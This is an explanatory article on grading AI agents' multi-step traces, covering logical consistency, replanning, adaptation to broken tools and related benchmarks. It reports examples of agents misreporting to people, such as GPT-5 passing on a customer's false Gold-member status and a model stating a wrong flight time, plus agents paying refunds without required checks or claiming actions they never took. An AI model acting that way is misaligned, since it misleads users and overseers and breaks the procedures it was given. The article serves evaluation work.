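# Grading the reasoning of AI agents: logical consistency, adaptation and error recognition

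## What an agent's trace contains and what can be graded in it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It calls tools, such as a search engine, a database or a payment system, and uses the results to choose its next step. Each run leaves a record, called a trace or trajectory, of what the model wrote, which tools it called and what they returned.

An evaluator can score only the result of an agent's run, or can also score the steps in its trace. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond the Final Answer* that benchmarks for tool-using agents mostly score only the result. Two agents with the same accuracy then get the same score, even if one went straight to the answer and the other made redundant calls and invented facts on the way. Three properties evaluators look for in the steps are logical consistency, adaptive reasoning and error recognition.

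### The agent loop and its record

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave the loop its usual form by prompting a language model to alternate between thoughts and actions. After each action, the environment returns an observation. A thought has no effect outside the model and produces no observation, but it is added to the context, the text that the model reads before its next move. In their question-answering tests, the model's only actions were to search Wikipedia for a page, look up a string on that page, and finish with an answer. In tasks that needed many actions, such as a text-based game, the model wrote thoughts only occasionally, so a trace can contain actions with no stated reason before them.

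Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, writes a trace as follows (with the steps renumbered to start at 1):

τ = (g, s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, a), where sₜ = (hₜ, cₜ, oₜ)

The letter g stands for the goal, usually the user's request, and a for the final reply. Each step sₜ consists of a thought hₜ, a tool call cₜ (the name of the tool and its arguments) and an observation oₜ. Kim and colleagues use almost the same scheme, but they list the tool and its input separately and put the answer in the last step.

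Commercial logs hold somewhat more. OpenAI's *Evaluate agent workflows* lists model calls, tool calls, guardrails (automatic checks on what goes in or out) and handoffs from one agent to another. Even a complete log may leave out the state of the world at the end of the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by telling the user it has booked a flight, which is true only if the airline's database contains a reservation.

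### A refund as an example

The following example run uses the procedure and tools from Mohammadi's simulated support desk, but the customer, goods and sums are invented. A customer writes in to ask for a refund on a pair of headphones.

| Step | Thought | Tool call | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirm who is asking | get_customer (email address) | Identity confirmed |
| 2 | Find the purchase | lookup_order (order number) | Headphones, $80, delivered 12 days ago to this customer |
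| 3 | Read the rules for this item | get_policy (headphones) | Full refund within 30 days |
| 4 | Confirm before moving money | check_eligibility (order number) | Eligible, $80 authorised |
| 5 | Pay the authorised amount | issue_refund (order number, $80) | Refund issued |
| 6 | Tell the customer | reply ("We have refunded $80") | Message sent |

If step 4 is deleted, the payment tool still accepts the call, because Mohammadi built the desk to be as permissive as a real payment system, which moves money whether or not anyone ran the check. The customer still receives $80 and the same reply, so the outcome doesn't reveal the missing step.

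The omission was harmless only because of the facts of this order. If the policy had imposed a $12 restocking fee, an agent that skipped the check and paid back the order total would have refunded $80 instead of $68. Mohammadi's desk also receives requests for orders that belong to someone else or that the company has already refunded, and the agent should pay nothing and escalate those cases. An agent that habitually skips step 4 would do badly on them, even though it would handle the headphones refund well.

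### Outcomes, steps, thoughts and actions

Outcome grading scores only a run's final answer or the final state of the environment, while process grading scores the steps that led there. For the refund, an outcome grader checks whether the right customer received the right amount. A process grader also checks whether the agent established eligibility before it paid.

An outcome grader's verdict can depend on whether it uses the final answer or the final state. In the restocking fee case, checking the payments database immediately reveals the extra $12. Someone reading the reply can find it only if the reply gives the amount and they know about the fee.

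Evaluators often mix the two kinds of grading. Anthropic's sketch of a grading scheme for a refund agent combines a check of the final state (ticket resolved, refund processed) with a list of required tool calls, a ten-turn limit and questions for a language model, such as whether the reply rests on what the policy tool returned. The required calls are an identity check, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation. This type of process grade covers only the steps its designer listed, so a run that never checked eligibility could still pass.

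An evaluator grading the process can grade actions or thoughts. Actions are easier to grade because a program can compare a tool's arguments with earlier observations, while thoughts are prose that someone has to interpret. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends mechanical checks over judgments of plausibility where possible, and suggests replaying the tool calls in agent traces.

An agent's thoughts can contain faults that don't show up in its actions, and vice versa. Suppose the agent writes after step 3 that the policy allows 60 days, when the observation gave the limit as 30. The order is 12 days old, so every later call is still correct, and a grader who reads only the actions will miss the misread policy. If the agent instead writes "I must confirm eligibility first" and then calls issue_refund without doing so, a grader who reads only the thoughts will miss the unchecked payment.

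### What counts as sound reasoning

A reasoning step is sound if the information available to the agent at that step justifies it. At step t, this information consists of the task, the instructions and the observations o₁ to oₜ₋₁. A thought that they support is grounded. Later information does not count. If the eligibility service works from stale data and approves a refund that the company already paid last week, the company pays twice, but the agent's reasoning was still sound. The run that skipped the check reached the right outcome despite an unsound step.

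People find it hard to judge the quality of a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described medical decisions and monetary gambles, along with their outcomes, to students in five studies. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, but they still rated the thinking as better when the result was good. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a replication of the first of these studies, with 692 participants instead of 20, that also found an effect of outcomes on ratings. Neither paper involved AI traces, but anyone who grades steps while knowing how the run ended is exposed to the same bias, so it seems prudent to withhold the ending from graders where feasible.

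Logical consistency requires each thought and action to follow from the task, the instructions and the observations so far, and to contradict none of them. Adaptive reasoning requires the agent to change its plan when an observation gives it reason to, for instance when a tool fails. Error recognition requires the agent to notice when one of its own steps or a result it received is wrong, and then correct or report it.

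These criteria overlap, as do those in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey that sorts criteria for written reasoning into groundedness, validity, coherence and utility and notes that a single step can fail several of them. For example, if an agent's order lookup times out and it then tells the customer that no such order exists, it has made a claim that no observation supports, failed to try another way to find the order, and mistaken a tool failure for a search result.

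### Who grades, and what they need to see

The grader can be a person, a set of fixed rules in code, or a judge, which is a language model that receives all or part of a trace and returns a grade. In Anthropic's comparison of the three, code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it misgrades valid behavior that the programmer did not foresee. Judges can handle open-ended text, but they cost more than code, their verdicts vary from one call to the next, and someone has to calibrate them against human graders. Human experts set the standard for the other two, but they are slow and expensive.

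Fixed rules require calls, arguments and observations in structured form. Mohammadi's rule checker goes through a trace once, tracking the values established by the request and the observations. It applies eight rules on matters including the order of steps, the amounts and the customer's identity. A refund without a prior eligibility check breaks one of these rules. The checker does not process prose, so it cannot detect an invented promise in the agent's reply.

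A judge's ability to grade an agent depends heavily on which parts of the trace the evaluator provides. If the judge receives only the request and the reply, no model, however capable, can distinguish the proper refund from the one issued without an eligibility check, because the two inputs are identical. The judge also needs the agent's steps and the company's procedure, since without the procedure it can only guess that a check was required.

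Human graders need the same material and enough expertise to use it. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for the individual steps of tool-using agents. Annotators needed at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year of experience with language models, and they had to pass a test. Pilot studies had shown that single steps in tool-heavy tasks are often ambiguous, so the researchers also gave annotators official solutions and the labels of three language models, and told them to verify every step independently.

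### Origins in school mathematics

The distinction between process and outcome came into this field largely through work on arithmetic. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of training a language model on grade-school word problems. One model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people, while the other learned from those of its own attempts that reached the correct final answer, regardless of their reasoning.

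The researchers measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution had at least one step that human annotators judged wrong. The model trained on answers had a final-answer error of 23.5%, close to the 22.3% of the model trained on full solutions. Their trace errors differed more, at 19.8% and 11.4%. These trace errors vary widely depending on whether one annotator or both had to see a mistake, from 7.9% to 31.7% for the first model and from 4.8% to 18.0% for the second. The best system in the study, which combined imitation with reinforcement learning against a learned scoring model, had a trace error of 3.4%, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier work.

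In one of their examples, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice on each outing, and the task is to find how many masks he needs for two days. The model correctly computed six masks a day, but then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", which is meaningless. It still multiplied by two and reached the correct answer, 12.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) used step labels on a larger scale. Human annotators labelled about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions to mathematics problems. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, is mainly used to train process reward models, which score each step of a solution. According to Mohammadi's review of this work, step-level feedback in mathematics produced better verifiers than feedback on final answers.

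Human labels are expensive, and *LeanPRM* (2026) describes how later projects reduced that expense. Math-Shepherd, for example, lets a model continue from a given step many times and rates the step by how often the continuations reach the correct answer. This saves labour, but it makes the step's grade depend on the outcome again. The unchecked refund of the headphones would score well, because every continuation from it could end with the right sum in the right account.

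Uesato and colleagues cautioned that their results in mathematics might not generalize, because they expected process and outcome to agree more closely there than in other domains. Wrong reasoning seldom leads to the right number, but an agent that manipulates its users may earn better satisfaction ratings. They also warned that written reasoning may not reflect what happens inside the model, which later experiments have tested directly.

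### What changes when the model acts

Many tasks have several valid paths. An agent might look up the order before verifying the customer or after, and unless the company's procedure fixes the sequence, either way gives it the same information before any money moves. A grader that compares the run with a single reference trace would mark down an agent that used the other sequence. Kim and colleagues found this problem in an existing benchmark that supplies one reference trace per request, and point out that annotating every valid trace would be prohibitively expensive.

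Anthropic goes further, concluding that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took, since agents regularly find approaches that the designers did not anticipate. In one flight-booking test, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, although the user got a better result. This is a good argument against scripts that demand exact tool calls in an exact order, but a weaker one where the procedure is part of the task, such as when a check must come before a payment.

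An agent's actions also change its environment, often in uncertain ways, whereas in mathematics, according to *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), transitions from one state to the next are deterministic and known. Some effects are permanent even if the agent later recognizes its mistake; Fan and colleagues mention erroneous emails and deleted files. Other mistakes are easy to reverse. *AgentPRM* (2025) notes that a poor click on a website does little harm if the agent can press the back button, so many decisions are not clearly right or wrong. How much harm a wrong step does therefore depends on what it affected. *PRO-Step* (2026) argues that when an agent reasons from retrieved documents, a grader must verify both that a step is logically valid and that the retrieved passages support it.

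Finally, tools can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. Kim and colleagues list changed interfaces, incompatible versions, timeouts and limits on the number of requests. Graders who could only mark steps right or wrong would blame the agent for these failures, so Fan and colleagues used three labels. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. An order lookup that times out gets 0, but repeating the failed call without changing approach gets −1. After an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Fan and colleagues labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs this way and found a mix of right and wrong steps in both successful and failed runs.

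## Logical consistency: checking each step against the evidence so far

Evaluators use "consistent" for several different comparisons, and an agent's run can pass one and fail another.

### Four meanings of "consistent"

| What the grader compares | A failure in the headphones refund |
|---|---|
| A thought with earlier observations | The policy tool returned a limit of 30 days, and the agent writes that the limit is 60 |
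| A thought with earlier thoughts | The agent writes that the order arrived 12 days ago, then that it arrived six weeks ago, and learned nothing new in between |
| An action with the thought before it | The agent writes "I must confirm eligibility first" and calls issue_refund |
| A message with what the agent saw and did | The agent paid $68 and tells the customer it paid $80 |

An agent that misreads the limit as 60 days and uses 60 for the rest of the run never contradicts itself, but it is wrong throughout. An agent can also contradict itself even when an observation supports each of its thoughts. For example, if the shop's order record and the carrier's tracking page give different delivery dates, the agent could use one date in one thought and the other in the next.

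### Testing thoughts against an evidence bank

Kim and colleagues built their grading method, TRACE, around the comparison of thoughts with observations. After each tool call, the method adds an entry to a list that they call the evidence bank. In the notation used above for the refund, the entry for step t and the bank after step t are:

eₜ = (cₜ, oₜ)

Eₜ = {e₁, e₂, …, eₜ}

An entry therefore holds the tool, the arguments and the result. The bank excludes the agent's thoughts, so the agent can't turn an invented fact into evidence by repeating it.

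A judge then tests each thought hₜ against Eₜ₋₁, the bank as it stood before that step's tool call. H(sₜ) is 1 if the thought is ungrounded and 0 if it is grounded. The score for the run is the share of steps with an ungrounded thought:

H(τ) = (H(s₁) + H(s₂) + … + H(sₙ)) / n

The bank is empty before step 1, but the judge can check the first thought against the user's request and any input files, which its prompt also includes. The prompt allows thoughts that plan the next action or make reasonable inferences. For example, if the request is about beer, the agent may infer that a bottle in a picture is a beer bottle. A thought fails if it states a specific, checkable fact that is missing from the evidence or contradicts it.

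Here is the refund again, with one misreading added at step 4.

| Step | Latest entry in the bank | Thought | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Confirm who is asking | 0 |
| 2 | Identity confirmed | Find the purchase | 0 |
| 3 | Headphones, $80, delivered 12 days ago | Read the rules for this item | 0 |
| 4 | Full refund within 30 days | The policy allows 60 days, so confirm eligibility | 1 |
| 5 | Eligible, $80 authorised | Pay the authorised amount | 0 |
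| 6 | Refund issued | Tell the customer | 0 |

One thought in six is ungrounded, so the score is 1/6, or about 0.17. If the agent mentioned the 60-day limit again at step 5, the score would double to 2/6, although the agent misread the policy only once. Six more sound steps would instead halve the original score to 1/12. The formula also gives a harmless slip the same weight as an invented authorisation, so the score is hard to interpret without the list of ungrounded thoughts.

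Most of the thoughts in the table pass because they are plans and assert no facts. An agent that asserts little will therefore score well whatever else it does. Kim and colleagues reverse the score so that 1 is best. In their tests, the small model Mistral-7B scored 0.999 on groundedness, but its overall accuracy was about 1.5%. It avoided inventing facts by stopping when it decided it could not proceed.

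The verdicts also depend on the judge. Runs of another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, received a groundedness score of 0.68 when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge and 0.95 when Llama-3.3-70B was. Two agents' scores are comparable only if the same judge graded both.

The method has a larger gap for the refund example because it tests thoughts, not actions. Suppose the agent skips the eligibility check and writes "Refund the $80 for this order". The bank contains the order and its price, so the thought passes and the run gets a perfect score. If the agent makes the same mistake but writes "Pay the authorised amount", a judge may object that nobody has authorised anything, so whether the judge can detect the mistake depends on the agent's wording.

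### Checking actions and messages

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) grade what an agent does and tells people, but not its thoughts. Their framework, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, divides an agent's actions into reads (which retrieve information), writes (which change a database) and messages. It also separates the policy and instructions from the results tools return during the run.

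The framework has four consistency checks. In the table below, which uses simpler letters than the original, Rₜ, Wₜ and Mₜ are the agent's reads, writes and messages at step t, P is the policy and instructions, and O≤ₜ is every tool result up to step t. ∀t means "at every step", ⊆ means "is contained in", and ↔ means "matches in both directions".

| Check | Condition | In words | A failure in the refund |
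|---|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | ∀t: Rₜ, Wₜ and Mₜ satisfy P | The agent acts within the rules | It pays without the required eligibility check |
| Policy faithfulness | ∀t: policy claims in Mₜ ⊆ P | It states the rules correctly | It tells the customer that returns are open for 60 days |
| Execution consistency | ∀t: action claims in Mₜ ↔ (Rₜ, Wₜ) | It did what it claims to have done | It announces a refund and never calls issue_refund |
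| Data faithfulness | ∀t: data in Mₜ ⊆ O≤ₜ | It reports tool results correctly | It reports $80 when the tool returned $68 |

Policy compliance catches the missing eligibility check that the groundedness score can miss. Cao and colleagues introduce it as a comparison of writes with policy, but their formula covers all of the agent's actions. Covering reads as well as writes matters for privacy. If a shop's rules require an identity check before anyone opens an order, a comparison limited to writes would miss an agent that opens the order too early, because opening it only reads data.

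As written, the formula for execution consistency compares a message with the tool calls of the same step. In the refund example, the reply at step 6 describes a payment made at step 5, so a grader also has to check earlier steps. It has to check for omissions as well as false claims, because the list of error types includes both claiming an action that never happened and carrying out an action without telling the user.

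A case from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, shows what data faithfulness adds. A customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent, GPT-5, looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular". When she asked it to escalate the complaint, it passed her to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member. The benchmark gave the run full marks because the agent had made the required lookup and left the database unchanged. But the false summary would have given the human colleague a reason to grant the customer compensation she was not entitled to.

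In another run, the model Kimi-K2-Thinking wrote to a customer that a flight left at 5:00 PM, although the tool had returned 23:00. According to Cao and colleagues, the model had converted the time correctly in its reasoning and then put the wrong time in the message. A grader who read only the reasoning would have missed the error.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their checks have the opposite limitation, since they can't find faulty reasoning behind correct behaviour, such as a misread limit that the agent never mentions to the customer. The policy checks also need written rules, so they can't cover unwritten norms that experienced staff follow.

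Each check gives 1 or 0 for the whole run, so one false sentence in thirty turns has the same effect as ten. This suits deciding whether a run counts as a proper success, which is how Cao and colleagues use the checks. It is less useful for comparing two agents that both make mistakes, because the grade ignores how many mistakes each one made and how serious they were.

A zero may not be the agent's fault. In one τ-bench run, GPT-5 offered a simulated customer a new flight and asked her to confirm. She agreed and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no turn left to book the flight. The run still failed execution consistency, although Cao and colleagues attribute the failure to the simulator.

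### A wider definition

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, put far more under the heading of logical consistency. GPA stands for Goal-Plan-Action, and the framework, developed mainly at the data company Snowflake, looks for failures within and between an agent's goal, its plan and its actions. It has seven measures:

- Goal Fulfillment: whether the result satisfies the user's goal.
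- Plan Quality: whether the plan was a good one, given the tools available.
- Tool Selection: whether the agent chose the right tool for each subtask.
- Plan Adherence: whether it followed its plan.
- Tool Calling: whether the arguments were valid and the agent read the results correctly.
- Logical Consistency: described below.
- Execution Efficiency: whether it avoided redundant steps.

Jia and colleagues give each measure its own judge, which scores it from 0 to 3. Each judge's prompt combines a fixed definition with a part adapted to the agent, such as a description of its architecture and a few examples of errors. Evaluators can leave out a judge if the trace lacks the information it needs. For example, Jia and colleagues dropped the planning judges for a coding agent that wrote no explicit plans.

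Logical Consistency requires an agent to ground each step in the prior context and reasoning, follow its system instructions, acknowledge errors and recover from them, and finish every task it set itself. A run can score 3 only if the agent explicitly justifies every action and claim from the information before it. A score of 0 means frequent or severe breakdowns, such as invented facts and disregarded instructions. The judge's prompt only loosely describes the scores in between.

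Two examples from that prompt show how wide the definition is. In one, the agent's plan lacked the closing tag that its instructions required, which could break a program that reads the plan. In the other, the agent had to find out how long it took for women's share of computer scientists to fall by 13 percentage points. It skipped the search it had planned and answered "30 years" based on a statistic it recalled, so the answer could be false.

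There is a fair argument for grouping these faults, because instructions are part of what the agent knows at each step, and ignoring one contradicts the context much as misreading a tool result does. The argument is weaker for the rest of the definition. Acknowledging errors is a separate ability, and an agent can reason correctly from everything it has seen but run out of time before finishing its list. Unfinished tasks also overlap with Plan Adherence.

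Logical Consistency is a broad measure. Jia and colleagues sorted the errors that experts had marked in a research agent's traces, allowing each error to fall under several measures. Of the 281 errors in their test set, 140 came under Logical Consistency, more than under any other measure. A developer can therefore see from a low score that something is wrong, but not what kind of error to look for.

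Jia and colleagues also examined whether their judges flagged the same runs. Agreement between Logical Consistency and the other measures was low, with Cohen's kappa between −0.01 and 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Jia and colleagues conclude that the measures capture different kinds of failure. This is good evidence that Logical Consistency doesn't duplicate another measure, such as Tool Calling. It doesn't show that the faults within Logical Consistency are related to each other, because a mixture of unrelated faults could also overlap little with the other measures.

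Repeating the grading doesn't settle the matter either, because a judge can give stable scores while combining several faults into one number. Over five runs of the same judge on the same traces, Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic for several raters, was 0.73 for Logical Consistency with the research agent and 0.96 with the coding agent.

The mixture can also shift when someone tunes the prompt. Jia and colleagues used a program called GEPA to rewrite their prompts automatically, and the new Logical Consistency prompt has twelve groups of checks. Compliance with formats and instructions is marked as critical and comes before any check on evidence. Some of the other additions are useful for grading reasoning. The judge should look for phrases such as "we know that" where nothing earlier in the run established the fact. It should also look for code that prints a description of a search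 without running one, since the action clearly doesn't match the stated intention.

The broad definition works well enough as a first screen because it flags many kinds of fault for a reviewer. For diagnosis, the judge's list of issues, which gives the step where each one occurred, is more useful than the score. An evaluator can sort the issues into broken instructions, unsupported claims, contradictions and unfinished tasks, and count each kind.

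### Where the criterion misleads

**Background knowledge.** Kim and colleagues count a thought as a hallucination, even if it is true, when it rests on the model's own knowledge rather than the evidence bank, because they want to know whether the agent can choose and use the right tool. The rule fits their experiments, where agents were instructed not to do calculations by hand and to extract everything in an image with a tool, so relying on memory broke an instruction.

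The rule can be too strict in other cases. Suppose the order lookup gives the delivery date as 20 March, and the agent writes that the 30-day limit ends on 19 April. The date is right, but it depends on March having 31 days, which no tool reported. One judge might call this a reasonable inference and another an unsupported fact. The recalled statistic about computer scientists is different, because that figure was what the agent had to look up.

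Graders can avoid much of this trouble by labeling claims that contradict the evidence separately from claims that are absent from it. A contradiction is nearly always a fault. A claim that is absent from the evidence is a fault if the task or the instructions required the agent to look it up, or if an action with real consequences depends on it.

**False premises.** A run can be coherent and still rest on a mistake. To test their method, Kim and colleagues had a language model rewrite correct runs so that one thought misreported a tool's output and every later step followed logically from the false fact. One rewritten thought, for example, changed a beer called Magna to Heineken. A grader who checks only whether the thoughts agree with one another will pass these runs. Comparing the thoughts with the bank exposes the misreading, because the bank still contains the name Magna.

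Even the bank can contain the agent's inventions, because it stores the arguments of each call along with the result. If the agent goes on to search a menu for the price of Heineken, that name enters the bank as a search term. A judge could mistake it for evidence, so only the observations should count as support for a fact.

False premises can also come from the user. The judge in TRACE is given the user's request along with the evidence bank, so a thought that repeated the customer's claim to Gold membership might pass as grounded. The data faithfulness check would flag that thought because it accepts only tool results. But read strictly, it would also fault an agent for repeating the customer's own reason for a return, which no tool can confirm. It seems sensible to treat a user's words as good evidence of what the user wants, but not of facts that the agent can look up.

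An agent can be justified in changing its mind. Suppose that after step 3 the agent writes "This customer is due $80". The eligibility service then returns $68, because of a restocking fee that the policy page didn't mention, and the agent writes "Refund $68". The two thoughts contradict each other, but each was reasonable when the agent wrote it, and sticking to $80 would have been wrong.

Testing each thought against the bank as it stood at that step handles this case because the $68 enters the bank only after step 4. A judge that reads the whole trace at once can miss the order of events and report a contradiction. The agent is at fault when its answer changes and nothing in between explains the change, as when it goes from $80 to $68 with no new observation.

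Jia and colleagues' judge gives full marks for a correction only if the agent first acknowledges the earlier error. This acknowledgment makes a trace easier to audit, but an agent that changes $80 to $68 without comment may have reasoned just as well, so a missing explanation is weak evidence of bad reasoning.

### A checklist for graders

A grader should give each question its own verdict and record the step and the observation or rule that decided it. The grader should judge every step only on the information the agent had at that point.

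For each thought and the action that follows it:

1. Does the thought contradict a tool result, the request or an instruction?
2. Does it state a specific fact that appears in none of them? If so, did the agent have to look that fact up, or does an important action depend on it?
3. Does it contradict an earlier thought, with no new information to explain the change?
4. Does the action do what the thought proposed?
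5. Do the action and its arguments comply with the rules, including any check that must come first?

For each message to a user or colleague:

6. Do the facts match the tool results, and does the agent present unverified claims as claims?
7. Does every rule it states appear in the policy?
8. Did the agent do everything it reports, and does it report every change it made?

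## Planning and adaptation between tool calls

An agent can base every thought on evidence and still plan badly. It might look up facts it doesn't need, or keep to a plan after a tool result shows it won't work. A grader therefore has to judge both the plan as the agent wrote it and how the agent used and revised it during the run.

### Grading a plan before and during execution

Three of the seven GPA measures concern planning. For Plan Quality, the judge checks whether the written plan breaks the goal into the fewest workable steps, whether the available tools can carry them out, and whether any step looks up something the agent already knows. Jia and colleagues instruct the judge to ignore everything after the initial plan, but they also give it the whole trace, so outcome bias could still affect the grade.

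Plan Adherence compares the agent's actions with its plan. A skipped step counts against the agent even if the result is no worse. For full marks, the agent must justify every deviation by something external it could not have foreseen. In one example from the judge's prompt, an agent planned to find a climate report with its search tool but tried to open a file whose location it had never looked up.

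Tool Selection measures whether the agent chose the best available tool for each subtask, used the tools its instructions required, and avoided tools when it needed none.

A run can score high on one measure and low on another. An agent that exactly follows a refund plan with no eligibility check has perfect adherence but a poor plan. If the plan includes the check and the agent skips it, the plan is good but adherence is low. A third agent might follow its plan to "confirm the amount" by working it out from the policy page, when it should have chosen the eligibility tool, which returns the authorised amount directly.

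In Jia and colleagues' tests, the judges for these measures seldom flagged the same runs. Cohen's kappa was 0.05 between Plan Quality and Plan Adherence, 0.09 between Plan Quality and Tool Selection, and 0.26 between Plan Adherence and Tool Selection. The two figures involving Plan Quality are weak evidence, because human annotators attributed only 14 of the 281 errors in the test set to Plan Quality, and kappa tends to be low when one fault is rare.

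On the research agent's traces, the judge also graded Plan Quality less consistently than the other five measures tested. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63 over five runs of the same judge, and it rose to 0.81 after a program rewrote the prompt with more detailed scoring criteria.

### When the agent replans

Jia and colleagues grade a revised plan under Plan Quality, but here the judge does look at earlier tool results. It has to identify what triggered the change, decide whether that justified a new plan, and check that the new plan solves the problem. Suppose the order lookup shows that the company has already refunded the headphones. This is a good reason to replan, and passing the case to a colleague would solve the problem, but rereading the policy and then paying would not.

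The judge's prompt includes a real failure of this kind, in which two steps of an agent's plan failed and the agent responded with an "updated" plan identical to the original.

However, an agent is sometimes right to leave its plan unchanged. The search agent in these traces writes a new plan at least once every four tool calls, whether or not anything has gone wrong. If those calls went well, it can reasonably repeat the remaining steps. A grader should therefore first check whether anything called for a change, and fault an unchanged plan only if something did.

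Replanning can also hide a deviation. Plan Adherence compares each action with the latest plan, so an agent can write a new plan that omits the eligibility check and then follow that plan perfectly. A grader will notice the deviation only by also examining the reason for the new plan.

### Six kinds of planning error

Planning failures are easier to study if the evaluator separates them from failures of execution. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, do this by asking models for plans or next steps without running them. Their benchmark has 4,209 cases in five settings:

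- Holistic planning (1,109 cases): the model writes a complete plan and a list of tool calls before it sees any results.
- Step-wise planning (900): the model reads part of an existing run, including tool results, and predicts the next one to three actions.
- Extraneous tools (1,500): the list of tools includes plausible but useless ones.
- Broken tools (300): a tool has just failed, and the list includes a substitute.
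- Unsolvable tasks (400): the model should decline.

A judge decides whether each plan is correct, grades it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and marks any types of error it contains from a list of six.

| Type | Meaning | Example in the refund |
|---|---|---|
| E1: goal understanding | The plan pursues the wrong goal | It arranges an exchange |
| E2: premature conclusion or incompleteness | It stops too early or omits a subtask | It never replies to the customer |
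| E3: constraint violation | It breaks an explicit instruction | It omits the required eligibility check |
| E4: logic | A prerequisite is missing or the order makes no sense | It pays "the authorised amount" before finding out what that is |
| E5: tool use | It misunderstands what a tool does | It looks for the delivery date with get_policy |
| E6: hallucination | It relies on invented facts or tools | It calls a "waive_fee" tool that doesn't exist |

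The twelve models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are more useful for showing which settings are hard than for ranking current agents. All twelve did better at step-wise planning than at writing whole plans. GPT-5 wrote the most correct whole plans (74.5%), and Gemini 3 Pro had the best step-wise score (80.1%). The gap was far wider for weaker models such as GPT-4o, which scored 19.5% on whole plans and 57.6% on step-wise planning. Whole plans often broke explicit constraints, and 43.7% of GPT-4o's broke at least one. In step-wise planning, every model made logic errors most often.

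Adding useless tools lowers scores for whole plans more than scores for next steps. When Sun and colleagues added such tools to matched cases, GPT-5's score for whole plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, while its step-wise score fell from 85.3% to 78.7%. Part of this drop comes from the grading rule, because the judge had to count any use of an added tool as an error, even if the call would have done no harm.

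Many models also failed to notice that they lacked information. In one case, a user asked the agent to update a Twitter profile with a phrase the user had mentioned only in a phone call. GPT-5 declined 40% of tasks with missing information and 80% of those with contradictory constraints, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 19% and 72%. An agent can see a contradiction in the request itself, but it can only notice missing information by asking what it would need to know.

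### Responding to a failed tool

In the broken-tool setting, Sun and colleagues sort each response into one of five groups: using the designated substitute, using another tool, retrying the broken one, refusing to continue, and anything else. They regard the substitute as the best choice. GPT-5 chose it in 76.3% of cases and GPT-4o in 42.3%.

This makes GPT-4o look much less adaptable, but in another 46.3% of cases it turned to a different tool. The paper says in one place that the model took a different action in these cases, and in another that it solved the problem with another valid tool. If the second description is right, the two models adapted at similar rates, 93.6% and 88.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a clearer weakness, since it called the broken tool again in 24.3% of cases.

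TRACE, the method of Kim and colleagues, has an adaptivity score for the same situation. If the tool call at step t fails, the judge grades the next step:

Adp(sₜ₊₁) = 1 if the thought hₜ₊₁ acknowledges the failure and the call cₜ₊₁ is a sensible alternative, and 0 otherwise.

An agent's overall score is the share of failures after which it adapted. Suppose check_eligibility is unavailable in the refund example, and the shop has a second tool, verify_refund, that does the same job.

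| Next thought | Next action | Likely score | Was it the right response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The check is down, so use verify_refund" | verify_refund | 1 | Yes |
| "Check eligibility" | check_eligibility again | 0 | No, though one retry after a timeout can be sensible |
| "The check is down, so use the order total" | issue_refund ($80) | Possibly 1 | No, because nobody has authorised the payment |
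| "Both checks are down, so a colleague must decide" | Escalate | Possibly 0 | Yes |

The scores in the last two rows are uncertain because of the judge's prompt. Under it, the judge counts any new approach as adaptive and giving up as non-adaptive, with no mention of required procedures. The judge could therefore score an agent as adaptive for paying without authorisation and as non-adaptive for escalating. The judge also sees only the thought, although the definition covers the action too, so an agent that wrote "use verify_refund" and then called issue_refund could still score 1. Graders can fix both problems by giving the judge the next action and the procedure.

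Kim and colleagues tested adaptivity by adding four fake tools, such as "FastOCR" beside the real "OCR", which reads text in images. The fake tools had the same descriptions as the real ones but always returned a message that they were unavailable. Averaged over four judges, Llama-3.3-70B adapted in 88% of cases and o3-mini in 63%, although o3-mini had higher overall accuracy (53% against 37%). Measuring adaptivity therefore gives information that accuracy alone does not. But this test covers an easy form of adaptivity, because the tool the agent needed was listed under almost the same name. It also leaves out the agent's own errors.

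### Reflection between tool calls

Most tool calls succeed, but their results can still give an agent reason to change course. For example, the policy tool might return a rule that the shop refunds headphones only if the box is unopened. A grader can't observe the agent's reflection directly, but can compare the latest result with the agent's next thought and action.

| Question | Good sign | Bad sign |
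|---|---|---|
| Did the agent use the last result? | It notes the condition about the box | It writes "The policy allows refunds" |
| Did it revise a belief that the result contradicted? | It drops its earlier assumption that any return within 30 days qualifies | It repeats the assumption |
| Did it notice missing information? | It sees that nobody has said whether the box is open | It assumes the box is unopened |
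| Did it choose the next step accordingly? | It asks the customer | It pays |

The last question matters most, because an agent can write that it needs to know whether the box is open and then pay anyway, or it can ask the customer without writing anything first.

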